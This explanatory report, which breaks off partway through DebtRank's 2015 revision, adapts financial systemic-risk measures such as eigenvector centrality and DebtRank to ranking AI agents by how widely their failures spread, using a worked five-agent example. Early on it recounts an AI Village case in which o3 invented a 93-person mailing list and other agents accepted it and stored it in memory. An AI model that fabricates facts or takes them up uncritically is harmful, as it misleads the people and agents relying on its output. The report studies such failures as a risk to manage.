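# Eigenvector Centrality and DebtRank as Measures of Which AI Agents Could Spread a Failure Through a Whole System

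## What does it mean for one AI agent to be systemically important?

An AI agent is systemically important when its failure would damage a large part of the system around it, beyond its own task. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. They add that "systemic" refers to the extent of the consequences, so a systemic event may be quite improbable. Researchers who study lending between banks use several measures to rank banks by the damage each could spread, including eigenvector centrality and DebtRank. Eigenvector centrality scores each node of a network by the scores of the nodes it connects to. DebtRank estimates the share of a network's total value that one failure would put in distress. Both work on any network whose links have a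 direction and a strength, so in principle they can rank AI agents too.

### Agents that act on each other's output

In this report, an agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that is set up to carry out a role and whose output other agents or people act on. Software around the model lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Any channel for such an effect counts as a link, whether it is a structured request from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that two agents read and write.

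In mid-2026, the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents by design. The main exception was coding, where some products have one agent split up a job and start several worker agents on the pieces. Elsewhere, agents mostly interacted unintentionally, through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A map of a deployment that shows only the designed connections will therefore miss some of the links between agents.

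A small, well-documented cascade shows how an error travels along such links. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat while each works on its own computer. In May and June 2025, four of them were organising a party in San Francisco to celebrate "Resonance", a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

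The timeline in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) includes an organiser's diagnosis, sent to the agents at the time: one of them had probably hallucinated the data, and then all of them had recorded it in memory. Reid and colleagues put the cost at more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents ran for two hours a day, so that was the whole of those four days. (The party went ahead anyway, with 23 guests.)

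An agent in this position tends to treat what it receives as a premise. A human colleague might question a dubious figure, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a language-model agent "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically". Memory makes the problem worse. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the AI Village, describes how its agents condense their own histories into summaries. After enough rounds, only the conclusion survives, without the doubts that came with it, and the agent starts its next session treating that conclusion as fact.

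The damage an error does depends heavily on where it starts. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents. The first forecasts demand and misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The second orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the third reorganises the factory around them, and the fourth books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. If only the trucking agent had misread the chart, the company would just have hired too many trucks.

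### Networks, links and weights

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In a directed network, each link points from one node to another, and in a weighted network, each link has a number that gives its strength. Here the nodes are agents, and a link points from agent i to agent j if a failure of i would harm j.

The weight has to record how badly j would be affected, and a list of channels doesn't show that. In the AI Village, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the event and emailed an image to all the other agents, which ignored it completely, while the invented mailing list took over four days of work. Both travelled through working channels between the same agents, and the operators wrote that they were still exploring why some information enters the agents' collective memory and other information does not. Weights between agents therefore need to be measured through experiments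 or logs.

The impact matrix, W, contains all the weights. Its entry W_ij, in row i and column j, is a number from 0 to 1 for how much a complete failure of node i directly harms node j, where 0 means no direct harm and 1 means that j would fail as well. The matrix need not be symmetric, because a coding agent may depend entirely on a planning agent that barely uses the coding agent's replies. A node can also fail partially, and the bank literature describes its condition as a level of distress from 0 (sound) to 1 (failed).

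### What a loan between banks contributes

For banks, the weights come from accounting. When one bank lends to another, the loan is an asset of the lender and a debt of the borrower. A bank's equity is its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, so its equity is 8. If a borrower that owes it 6 collapses and repays nothing, the bank's equity falls to 2. The bank has lost three quarters of its equity but survives. If the borrower had owed it 10, the loss would have exceeded the bank's equity. The bank would then have defaulted, meaning that it could no longer cover its debts, and its lenders would have taken losses too.

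Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, turn this into a formula. Write A_ji for the amount that bank j has lent to bank i, and E_j for the equity of bank j. Then

W_ij = min(1, A_ji / E_j)

In the example, the weight is 6/8, or 0.75. With the larger loan it would be 10/8, but the formula caps it at 1 because losing all its equity is already enough to make a bank fail. The formula assumes that the lender recovers nothing in the short run. It divides the loan by the lender's equity, not the size of its business, so the same loan of 6 has a weight of only 0.1 for a bank with equity of 60. Banks with little equity therefore have high weights pointing at them from almost every borrower.

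The order of the subscripts reverses between the two sides of the formula because money goes from lender to borrower and harm goes the other way. AI agents are simpler because harm travels in the same direction as the output, from the agent that writes it to the agent that reads it.

Harm to a large bank matters more than the same degree of harm to a tiny one, so each node also gets a value weight, v, which is its share of the system's total value. Battiston and colleagues use a bank's share of all the lending in the network, and note that other proxies would work. The share of the system's value that a failure of i harms directly is the sum of the entries in row i, each multiplied by the value weight of the node harmed. This sum includes only harm to i's immediate neighbours. In the manufacturer's case, it would count the rush orders but miss any factory disruption that reached the planning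 agent through them. Eigenvector centrality and DebtRank are two ways to follow the harm further.

### From "too big to fail" to "too central to fail"

A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that a government feels compelled to rescue it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, size looked like an incomplete test. In the speech *Interconnectedness and Systemic Risk*, Yellen (2013), then vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, recalled that losses on investments made with borrowed money had hit a few "important, but perhaps not essential" institutions. By 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, was defining systemically important institutions by their "size, complexity and systemic interconnectedness", according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions*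 (2014).

Battiston and colleagues proposed the phrase "too central to fail" in their DebtRank paper to add to the debate on bank size. A later review, *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), credits them with bringing the idea into that debate by showing that relatively small banks can be among the most systemically important.

Regulators took up the concern that a bank can be "too central to fail", but they did not adopt a network measure of centrality. The international standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), bases a bank's score on the average of five equally weighted categories, including size and interconnectedness. The interconnectedness category adds up what a bank has lent to other financial firms, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued. Two banks with the same totals get the same interconnectedness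 score, even if one deals with firms that could bring down half the market and the other with firms at its edge. The Committee gave its reasons in a footnote to the 2019 version: models of systemic importance were at "a very early stage of development", and there were doubts about how robust their results were. "Too central to fail" is therefore better read as a research programme that influenced regulation than as a rule that regulators apply.

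### Likelihood, harm and exposure

It is easy to call an agent "risky" and mean any of three things:

- **Likelihood:** how probable is it that the agent fails?
- **Harm:** if it fails, how much damage spreads to the rest of the system?
- **Exposure:** how much does the agent suffer when others fail?

The mailing list incident involved all of these factors. The AI Village's operators observed that o3 hallucinated a lot compared with the other agents (likelihood), and that the others were prone to take things at face value and write them into memory (exposure). The harm was large because every other agent received o3's claim and acted on it. If they had ignored it, as they ignored Gemini's artwork, o3 would have been just as unreliable but the list would have done almost no harm.

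The Basel Committee wants a bank's systemic importance to reflect the impact of its failure "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". Regulators address likelihood afterwards by requiring banks with high scores to hold more capital, which makes them less likely to fail.

The harm an agent's failure would cause can also differ from the agent's exposure to other agents' failures. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) measures the two separately for each bank. A bank's impact is the share of the system's equity that its default would destroy, and its vulnerability is its own average loss when another bank defaults. An agent that summarises all the other agents' work for an archive that nobody opens would be highly exposed but nearly harmless. An agent that supplies figures to all the others and reads nothing from them could cause a lot of harm but would have little exposure.

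DebtRank measures how much harm an agent's failure could do to the system. The eigenvector method produces two sets of scores, one for that harm and one for each agent's exposure to failures elsewhere. Neither method estimates how likely an agent is to fail, which an operator must find out by testing the agents. Risk ordinarily combines the probability of a failure with its severity, so a high-ranking agent that almost never errs may deserve less worry than an unreliable one in the middle of the list.

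### A five-agent example

A small invented network of five agents that build a piece of software makes the two methods easier to follow. Searcher looks up documentation and passes its findings to Planner, which breaks the job into steps. Coder writes the code and sends Planner short progress notes. Tester runs the code and returns the results to Planner. Reporter describes the finished code for the people who ordered it. The link weights are made up for illustration, not measured from real agents.

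| A failure of … | harms Searcher | harms Planner | harms Coder | harms Tester | harms Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searcher** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Planner** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coder** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Tester** | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reporter** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is the impact matrix W of the example. Each row shows the harm an agent does, and each column shows the harm it receives. The 0.9 in the top row means that if Searcher failed completely, with all its findings wrong, that alone would raise Planner's distress to 0.9.

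Searcher's column is all zeros because no other agent can harm it. Reporter's row is all zeros because no agent reads what it writes. The other three agents form two loops. Harm can go from Planner to Coder and directly back to Planner, or from Planner to Coder to Tester and back to Planner. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) addresses such loops, linking self-reinforcing group behaviour to systems where each model's decision becomes an input for other models.

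Agents have no balance sheets that would supply the value weights, so the analyst has to choose them. The example gives each agent an equal weight of 0.2. A company that looks only at Reporter's description might reasonably put most of the weight on Reporter, and one that ships the code without reading the description might put most of it on Coder.

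## How does the principal eigenvector rank agents, and when does it fail?

Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if it can harm other agents that have high scores themselves. A simpler measure is an agent's direct harm, which is the sum of its row in the impact matrix. In the five-agent example, Coder has the highest sum at 1.4, followed by Searcher at 0.9 and Planner at 0.8. But half of Coder's total is harm to Reporter, which can't pass it on, while Searcher's errors all go to Planner, whose instructions Coder then works from. Row sums don't reflect this difference because they weight harm equally whichever agent receives it.

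### Scores that depend on other scores

*Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces ranking by the principal eigenvector to chess. In 1873, the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed making tournament scores more precise by replacing each player's score with the sum of the scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with. The mathematician Edmund Landau objected in 1895 that the ranking depends on how many times this step is repeated. He proposed using scores that would all be multiplied by the same number if the step were repeated.

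Researchers later reinvented the method several times. In 1949 the psychologist John Seeley applied a version of it to popularity among children, reasoning that being liked by someone well liked matters more. In 1958 Claude Berge extended Landau's version to any directed network and gave diagrams of who influences whom as an example. Battiston and colleagues use "feedback centrality" for all measures in which a node's score depends on its neighbours' scores.

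For AI agents, the definition is

c_i = (1/λ) Σ_j W_ij c_j

Here c_i is the influence score of agent i. Each agent j that i can harm contributes the weight of the link multiplied by j's score, and c_i is the sum of these contributions divided by λ, which is the same for every agent. A list of scores that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of W, and λ is its eigenvalue. A matrix can have several eigenvalues, and the ranking uses the largest, known as the principal eigenvalue. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that a matrix without negative entries has a principal eigenvalue that is zero or positive, and a matching eigenvector without negative entries. Only the ratios between scores matter, because doubling every score gives another solution.

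The definition is circular, but repeated multiplication usually solves it. Give every agent a score of 1. Replace each score with the sum Σ_j W_ij c_j, using the old scores on the right, then rescale the list so that Planner has 1 again. Repeat until the numbers settle:

| Round | Searcher | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
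| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Final | 1.41 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |

The first round gives the same ranking as the row totals, with Coder first. In the final ranking, Coder is third and Searcher is first, even though Searcher directly harms only one agent.

With so few agents, λ can also be found by hand. Writing out the equation for Planner, Coder and Tester and eliminating the scores leaves

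λ³ = 0.16λ + 0.16

which gives λ ≈ 0.640. Each 0.16 is the product of the weights around one of the two loops: 0.8 × 0.2 for Planner and Coder, and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 for the longer loop through Tester.

### How a failure grows or dies out

The same numbers describe how a small failure spreads. Suppose that in each round every agent passes on the distress it has just received, in proportion to the weights of its links:

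h_j(t+1) = Σ_i h_i(t) W_ij

This rule is linear, so doubling the distress going in doubles the distress coming out. It is a reasonable approximation only for small failures, because real distress can't exceed 1.

If agent i starts with distress x, then after t rounds the distress arriving at agent j is x times the entry for i and j in W^t, the impact matrix multiplied by itself t times. That entry covers every chain of t links from i to j: it multiplies the weights along each chain and adds up the products. When t is large, this comes close to

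h_j(t) ≈ x λ^t c_i u_j / Σ_k c_k u_k

where u is a second list of scores that the next part of this section explains. The approximation works because the initial distress can be split into parts that each grow or shrink by their own eigenvalue every round. The part that belongs to the largest eigenvalue eventually dwarfs the rest. In the example, the next-largest eigenvalues have a size of about 0.50, so their parts fade faster.

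The formula implies that, in the long run, a small failure changes by a factor of λ per round. With λ at 0.640, ten rounds shrink it to about 1% of its size. The starting agent affects the result only through its influence score, c_i. A small failure that starts at Searcher, whose score is 1.41, eventually leaves 2.25 times as much distress in each round as one of the same size that starts at Tester, whose score is 0.62.

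If λ is above 1, small failures grow until the limit on distress stops them. Markose, Giansante and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning of systemic risk in global banking*, compare this tipping point to the R number of an epidemic. Markose (2014) had already suggested that regulators monitor the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of banks' net debts relative to capital, and treat a value above a fixed threshold as a warning. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, worked backwards from a given final loss in a reconstructed network of 44 European banks. They found that as the largest eigenvalue rose, the smallest initial shock that could cause the loss became smaller and hit fewer banks.

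Loops determine whether λ can exceed 1. A single loop amplifies distress only if the product of its weights is greater than 1, as Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*. That can't happen in an impact matrix whose entries are at most 1, but the effects of loops that share a node add up, so together they can push λ above 1.

In a system with one planning agent and several identical workers, suppose the planner harms each worker with a weight of 0.8 and each worker harms the planner with a weight of 0.5. The weights in each planner-worker loop then multiply to 0.4. With one worker, λ is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63. With two it is 0.89, and with three it is 1.10. Adding the third worker raises λ above 1, so the system amplifies small failures instead of damping them, although none of the existing links has changed.

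In that example, the planner also becomes more exposed with each new worker. Bardoscia and colleagues showed that a network of banks can become unstable even when each bank's total exposure stays the same. They reconstructed networks of the top 50 European banks from 2013 balance sheets, starting with random links that formed no loops. They then added more links at random, adjusting the loans each time so that every bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks stayed fixed. Some networks became unstable with only 3% of all possible links in place. An operator who checks agents one at a time could miss a similar change in a network of agents.

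### Influence and vulnerability

A directed network has two principal eigenvectors. The right eigenvector gives the influence scores, c. The left eigenvector gives the vulnerability scores, u, which use the same λ but add up the links that point to an agent:

u_j = (1/λ) Σ_i u_i W_ij

An agent is vulnerable in this sense if agents that are themselves easily harmed can harm it. In the growth formula, u_j determines how much of the remaining distress ends up at agent j. With Planner set to 1 in both columns, the example gives:

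| Agent | Influence | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 1.41 | 0 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 |
| Coder | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Tester | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Reporter | 0 | 1.37 |

Searcher and Reporter swap places between the influence and vulnerability columns because Searcher feeds errors into the loops but receives none, while Reporter receives errors from the loops but sends none back. Agents that rank high on influence may need their outputs checked before others use them, and agents that rank high on vulnerability may need their inputs checked.

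It is easy to compute the wrong eigenvector. Vigna recommends the left one when links represent endorsements, such as one person liking another, and the right one when they represent influence. Much of the literature deals with endorsements. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013), for example, defines its measures by a node's incoming links. Applied to an impact matrix, that convention ranks Searcher last and Reporter first, even though Reporter is the only agent that can't harm any other. Reversing every link before the calculation fixes this.

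Both columns describe the long run. *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* (Benzi and Klymko, 2013) interprets eigenvector centrality as the share of all very long walks through a network that start at a given node. (A walk is a chain of links that may visit the same node more than once.) When λ is well below 1, though, most of the damage happens on short walks. Under the linear rule, about 90% of the total harm from Coder's failure arrives within five rounds. The scores haven't settled by round five, when Tester is still slightly ahead of Coder. When failures die out quickly, the influence ranking mainly reflects the small amount of harm that arrives later, so it is most useful when λ is close to 1 or above it.

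The influence scores also don't count harm that stops at the agent it reaches. Changing the weight from Coder to Reporter from 0.7 to 0, or to 1, doesn't change any of the five scores. The formula doesn't include value weights either, so the scores would be the same even if Reporter's text were the only thing the customer reads.

### Workflows without loops

The method fails completely if the workflow is acyclic, meaning that no output ever returns to an agent that contributed to it. Suppose the company removes the progress notes from Coder to Planner and sends the test results to an archive instead of to Planner. This deletes the two links back to Planner, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and makes the workflow acyclic. The hypothetical manufacturer with the misread chart also has an acyclic workflow.

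Now, after three rounds of multiplication, only Searcher has a score above zero, because only Searcher starts a chain of three links. After four rounds, every score is zero. Bardoscia and colleagues note that the largest eigenvalue of a network without cycles is always zero, so the 1/λ in the definition divides by zero. The matrix still has an eigenvector without negative entries, but its only nonzero entry is Searcher's, so Planner and Coder tie with Reporter at zero.

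Errors still travel through this workflow. If Searcher fails completely, the weights along the chains give distress levels of 0.9 for Planner, 0.72 for Coder, 0.36 for Tester and 0.50 for Reporter. With equal value weights of 0.2, this distress amounts to about half of the system's total value. The zero eigenvalue shows that no failure can circulate forever, but it does not measure the damage done on a single pass.

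Adding a very weak link restores the ranking. If Tester harms Planner with a weight of 0.001, λ becomes 0.074, and the influence scores are 12.2 for Searcher, 1 for Planner, 0.09 for Coder and 0.01 for Tester. An experiment might not distinguish a weight of 0.001 from zero, yet whether the ranking exists depends on that difference. According to Vigna, a 1915 paper by Landau included an example of this kind of sensitivity, from correspondence with Oskar Perron, in which small changes to a matrix produced paradoxical results.

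### Several loops, or only one

Loops can also cause problems. A set of nodes is strongly connected if each node can reach all the others by following links. In the original example, Planner, Coder and Tester form such a set, and Searcher and Reporter are outside it.

Suppose the company also has a Writer and an Editor, which exchange drafts with each other and have no contact with the software team. Each harms the other with a weight of 0.6, so their loop has an eigenvalue of 0.6. The combined network's principal eigenvalue is the larger of this and the software team's 0.640, so Writer and Editor get an influence score of zero. If the weights between them rise to 0.7, all five software agents drop to zero instead, although nothing in the software team has changed.

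This happens because the failure that fades most slowly eventually makes up almost all of the remaining distress, even if both failures are tiny by then. Links between the two groups help only partly, because an agent's influence score is above zero only if its errors can reach the loops with the largest eigenvalue. Boldi and Vigna write that principal eigenvectors "fail to behave as expected" on networks that are not strongly connected. An operator could rank each group separately, but could not then compare Planner with Editor.

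Connected networks can have a milder version of the problem, called localization, in which the scores concentrate on a small part of the network. *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex* (2018) identifies three types of localization and concludes that they make eigenvector centrality unreliable.

A network that consists of a single loop has a different problem, because its scores may never settle. One example is a network of only Planner, Coder and Tester, without the direct link from Coder back to Planner. Starting from 1, 1 and 1, repeated multiplication gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.32, then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. The three scores are equal again, so their proportions repeat every three steps. A valid eigenvector exists, with scores of 1, 0.68 and 0.74, but repeated multiplication never reaches it because the matrix has three eigenvalues of equal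 magnitude. In the original network, the scores settle because the loops of two and three links repeat at different intervals.

This defect lies in the procedure and is easy to repair. Benzi and Klymko replace the matrix W with (1 − ε)W + εI, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of scores unchanged. Each round then keeps a fraction of the old scores, so the oscillation dies out, and the eigenvectors stay the same.

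### Damped relatives

The other defects need a different measure. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz proposed counting walks of every length while giving longer ones less weight. Applied to harm, Katz centrality is

k = 1 + βW1 + β²W²1 + β³W³1 + …

where 1 is a list of ones and β is the damping factor. Each additional link multiplies a walk's contribution by β. The sum is finite as long as β is below 1/λ. In 1965 Charles Hubbell generalised the formula by replacing the list of ones with a separate starting value for each node.

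Battiston and colleagues adapt this idea to financial losses. Their damped impact I_i is

I_i = Σ_j W_ij v_j + β Σ_j W_ij I_j

or I = Wv + βWI for all nodes at once. (The I here is a list of impacts, not the identity matrix.) The first term is the share of the system's value that i harms directly. The second adds the impact of the nodes it harms, reduced by β. When all value weights are equal, damped impact and Katz centrality rank agents in the same order.

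The table shows the damped impact for the example, with value weights of 0.2. The last column uses the acyclic version of the network.

| Agent | Direct harm only (β = 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1, no links back to Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Planner | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Coder | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Tester | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0 |
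| Reporter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The acyclic workflow has a sensible ranking again, because short walks now count and the sum ends when there are no more links to follow. Scores in one group no longer fall to zero because of another group, since each agent's score includes the harm it does in its own group. A single loop causes no oscillation because later rounds add less and less. Harm to Reporter also counts, in proportion to Reporter's value weight.

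PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced in 1998 for ranking web pages, repairs the same structural defects in a slightly different way. A page's score is the sum of contributions from the pages that link to it, and each page divides its own score among all its links. Every page also gets a small fixed amount. To rank agents by the harm they do, one has to reverse the links, as some researchers have done for other networks since 2003, according to *Google matrix analysis of directed networks* (2014). The score of agent i is then

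p_i = α Σ_j (W_ij / s_j) p_j + (1 − α)/n

where s_j is the total of column j, n is the number of agents and α is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Agents with an empty column, such as Searcher, contribute nothing to the sum.

In the example, this puts Planner first with 0.13, followed by Coder with 0.12, Searcher with 0.10, Tester with 0.06 and Reporter with 0.03. Searcher falls to third because dividing by the column totals turns each weight into a share of all the direct harm that an agent could receive. The weight from Searcher to Planner falls from 0.9 to 0.6, while the weight from Planner to Coder rises from 0.8 to 1 because no other agent directly harms Coder.

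Dividing by the totals allows any α below 1, whatever λ is, but PageRank scores then don't reflect changes in the overall level of danger. If a software update made every agent twice as easily misled, all the weights would double and the scores would stay the same. Battiston and colleagues normalise the columns of W in the same way so that their damped impact is well defined. They acknowledge that the measure then doesn't change when the overall impact on a node increases, as it may in a crisis.

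### The cost of choosing β

Without normalisation, damped impact does respond to such changes, but someone has to choose β, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first. In the example, Coder ranks first when β is below 0.625 and Searcher does when it is above. Planner overtakes Coder at about 0.79.

Benzi and Klymko proved that this shift occurs in any strongly connected network. As β approaches zero, the Katz ranking approaches the ranking by row totals, and as β approaches 1/λ, it approaches the ranking by the right eigenvector. They describe β as a "knob" for moving between local and global influence. After tests on social, biological, computer and other networks, they recommend values between 0.5/λ and 0.9/λ, because values outside that range give nearly the same rankings as one of the two extremes. For the five agents, the recommended range is 0.78 to 1.41, and Searcher ranks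 first throughout it.

That rule identifies the values for which Katz centrality adds something to the simpler measures, but not the value that best describes how errors spread. In the damped impact formula, β sets how much an indirect harm counts compared with a direct one. If the weights are accurate and harm is linear, the natural choice is 1. Weights measured in a working system already include the effect of people or automatic checks catching some errors between steps, so lowering β to account for those checks would count them twice. Finding the best value would take tests that follow errors through several real agents.

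Setting β to 1 gives a finite sum only if λ is below 1, which rules out the planner with three workers. Even then, the sum doesn't cap an agent's distress. When Planner fails completely in the five-agent example, Coder's total comes to 1.18, although 1 already means complete failure. The total for Planner's impact, 0.61, also includes 0.09 for distress that travels around the loops and returns to Planner. DebtRank avoids these problems by capping distress at 1, leaving out the first node's own loss and letting each node pass on distress only once.

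## How does DebtRank calculate the damage from one failure?

DebtRank simulates a failure that starts with one node in distress. The distress spreads along the links for a limited number of steps, and the score is the share of the system's value that the other nodes have lost by the end. Battiston and colleagues designed it in 2012 to correct the damped impact formula, which counts the same harm again every time it travels around a loop.

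When Planner fails completely in the five-agent network, Coder's first 0.8 of distress sends 0.32 back to Planner through the two loops. With β at 1, the formula passes this on again as new distress, which is how Coder's total reaches 1.18. But Planner had already failed completely, so it had no further harm to pass on.

Battiston and colleagues accept that harm can come back once to the node where it started, but not that it keeps circulating. They therefore exclude any walk that uses the same link twice. They keep every link in the network because the simplest fix, deleting the loops, would remove many real links and strongly underestimate the damage.

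### Each node passes on distress once

The inputs are the impact matrix and the value weights. For banks, each weight is the loan divided by the lender's equity, capped at 1. Each node has a level of distress, h, and is in one of three states:

- **Undistressed:** no distress has reached the node yet.
- **Distressed:** the node has just received its first distress and will pass it on in the next step.
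- **Inactive:** the node has passed on its distress and will not do so again.

A distressed node becomes inactive after one step, even if its distress level is only 0.1, so an inactive node has not necessarily failed. It can still receive more distress.

At step 1, the failing node i has h_i = 1 and is distressed, while all the others are at 0 and undistressed. (A partial failure starts at a lower level.) At each later step, the distress of every node j becomes

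h_j(t) = min{1, h_j(t−1) + Σ_i W_ij h_i(t−1)}

where the sum includes only the nodes i that were in the distressed state at step t−1. The algorithm first updates all the distress levels together, then all the states. It stops when no node is in the distressed state. If that happens at step T, the DebtRank of node i is

R_i = Σ_j h_j(T) v_j − h_i(1) v_i

The subtraction removes the first node's own loss, so the score covers only the harm to the rest of the system.

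A DebtRank score is a share of the system's value, so a bank regulator can convert it into dollars. Battiston and colleagues count this as an advantage over eigenvector centrality, whose scores have no absolute economic meaning. For AI agents, what the score means depends on what the value weights represent.

### The five agents, step by step

The table follows a complete failure of Searcher, with each agent's state in brackets.

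| Step | Searcher | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (distressed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (inactive) | 0.9 (distressed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 (inactive) | 0.9 (inactive) | 0.72 (distressed) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (inactive) | 1 (inactive) | 0.72 (inactive) | 0.36 (distressed) | 0.504 (distressed) |
| 5 | 1 (inactive) | 1 (inactive) | 0.72 (inactive) | 0.36 (inactive) | 0.504 (inactive) |

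At step 4, Coder's progress notes add 0.2 × 0.72, or 0.144, to Planner's distress. This would raise it from 0.9 to 1.044, but distress is capped at 1. Tester's results would add another 0.144 at step 5, but Planner has already failed. Planner is also inactive by then, so it does not pass its increase on to Coder.

The other four agents end up with a total distress of 2.584. With equal value weights of 0.2, Searcher's DebtRank is therefore 0.517.

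The next table repeats the calculation for each agent. It has no column for harm to Searcher because nothing can harm Searcher. In the last column, Reporter has 0.8 of the system's value and each other agent has 0.05.

| A failure of … | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reporter | DebtRank, equal weights | DebtRank, mostly Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searcher** | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.504 | 0.517 | 0.507 |
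| **Planner** | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.352 | 0.508 |
| **Coder** | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.320 | 0.605 |
| **Tester** | 0.464 | 0.32 | – | 0.224 | 0.202 | 0.218 |
| **Reporter** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the order matches the influence ranking. It changes when most of the value is on Reporter, because only Coder harms Reporter directly. An error from Searcher or Planner has to go through Coder first and is weaker when it reaches Reporter.

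The choice of value weights therefore decides which agent comes first, and no measurement of the links can settle it.

DebtRank also works without loops. If the company removes the two links back to Planner, the influence ranking breaks down, but Searcher's DebtRank falls only from 0.517 to 0.497. The difference is the last 0.1 of Planner's distress, multiplied by its value weight. Planner stays at 0.352, Coder falls to 0.240, and Tester falls to zero because no other agent reads its results any more.

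### Distress that spreads before anything fails completely

In many earlier models of bank contagion, a bank passes losses to its lenders only if it defaults. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) describes the standard version, Furfine's algorithm. When a bank defaults, its lenders lose what they lent it. If that wipes out a lender's equity, the lender defaults too, and the process continues until there are no new defaults. Under this algorithm, a bank that has lost 90% of its equity has no effect on its lenders, because it has not defaulted.

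Such a model would give all five agents in the network a score of zero if the score counted only the other agents that fail as a result. None of the weights reaches 1, so no single failure makes another agent fail completely. Searcher's failure would leave Planner at 0.9, but the model would still treat Planner's instructions as sound.

For banks, the argument for DebtRank's rule is that a loan loses value as soon as the borrower weakens, because full repayment becomes less likely. Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, cite a Basel Committee estimate that two thirds of losses in the financial crisis came from such revaluations and the rest from direct defaults. Britain's Financial Services Authority estimated the share from revaluations at four fifths. The case looks at least as strong for AI agents, since a planning agent that has received mostly wrong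 information can keep running normally while it writes bad instructions.

However, DebtRank goes to the other extreme. It assumes that harm is linear, so a node with a distress level of 0.1 does exactly a tenth of the harm of a complete failure. A coding agent may well ignore one odd sentence in its instructions and still go badly wrong when half of them are false. Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2016), in *Distress Propagation in Complex Networks*, relax the assumption with a family of non-linear rules. In the version that *Network models of financial systemic risk* describes, each node passes on distress as if its level were

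f(h) = h e^(−α(1−h))

where α is zero or more. With α at 0, this is the linear rule. As α grows, partial distress counts for less and less, until only complete failures spread.

The choice affects the ranking. With α at 2 and equal value weights, a node with a distress level of 0.5 passes on distress as if its level were 0.18. Planner's score then falls to 0.289 and Coder's to 0.295, so Coder moves ahead. Planner loses more because most of its harm passes through a partly distressed Coder, while most of Coder's harm is direct. Agents with scores as close as 0.352 and 0.320 are therefore hard to rank without testing how small errors spread.

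### The 2015 revision

Letting each node pass on distress only once stops distress from circulating endlessly, but it also leaves out some real harm. A node that first receives a small shock passes it on and becomes inactive. If a much larger shock arrives later, the node absorbs it and passes on nothing. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) point out this problem in *DebtRank: A Microscopic Foundation for Shock Propagation* and derive a replacement from bank accounting.

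The derivation starts from the rule that a bank's equity equals its assets minus its debts at every step. Everything on the balance sheet stays fixed except the value of loans to other banks. The final assumption is that when a borrower loses some percentage of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same percentage in the next step.

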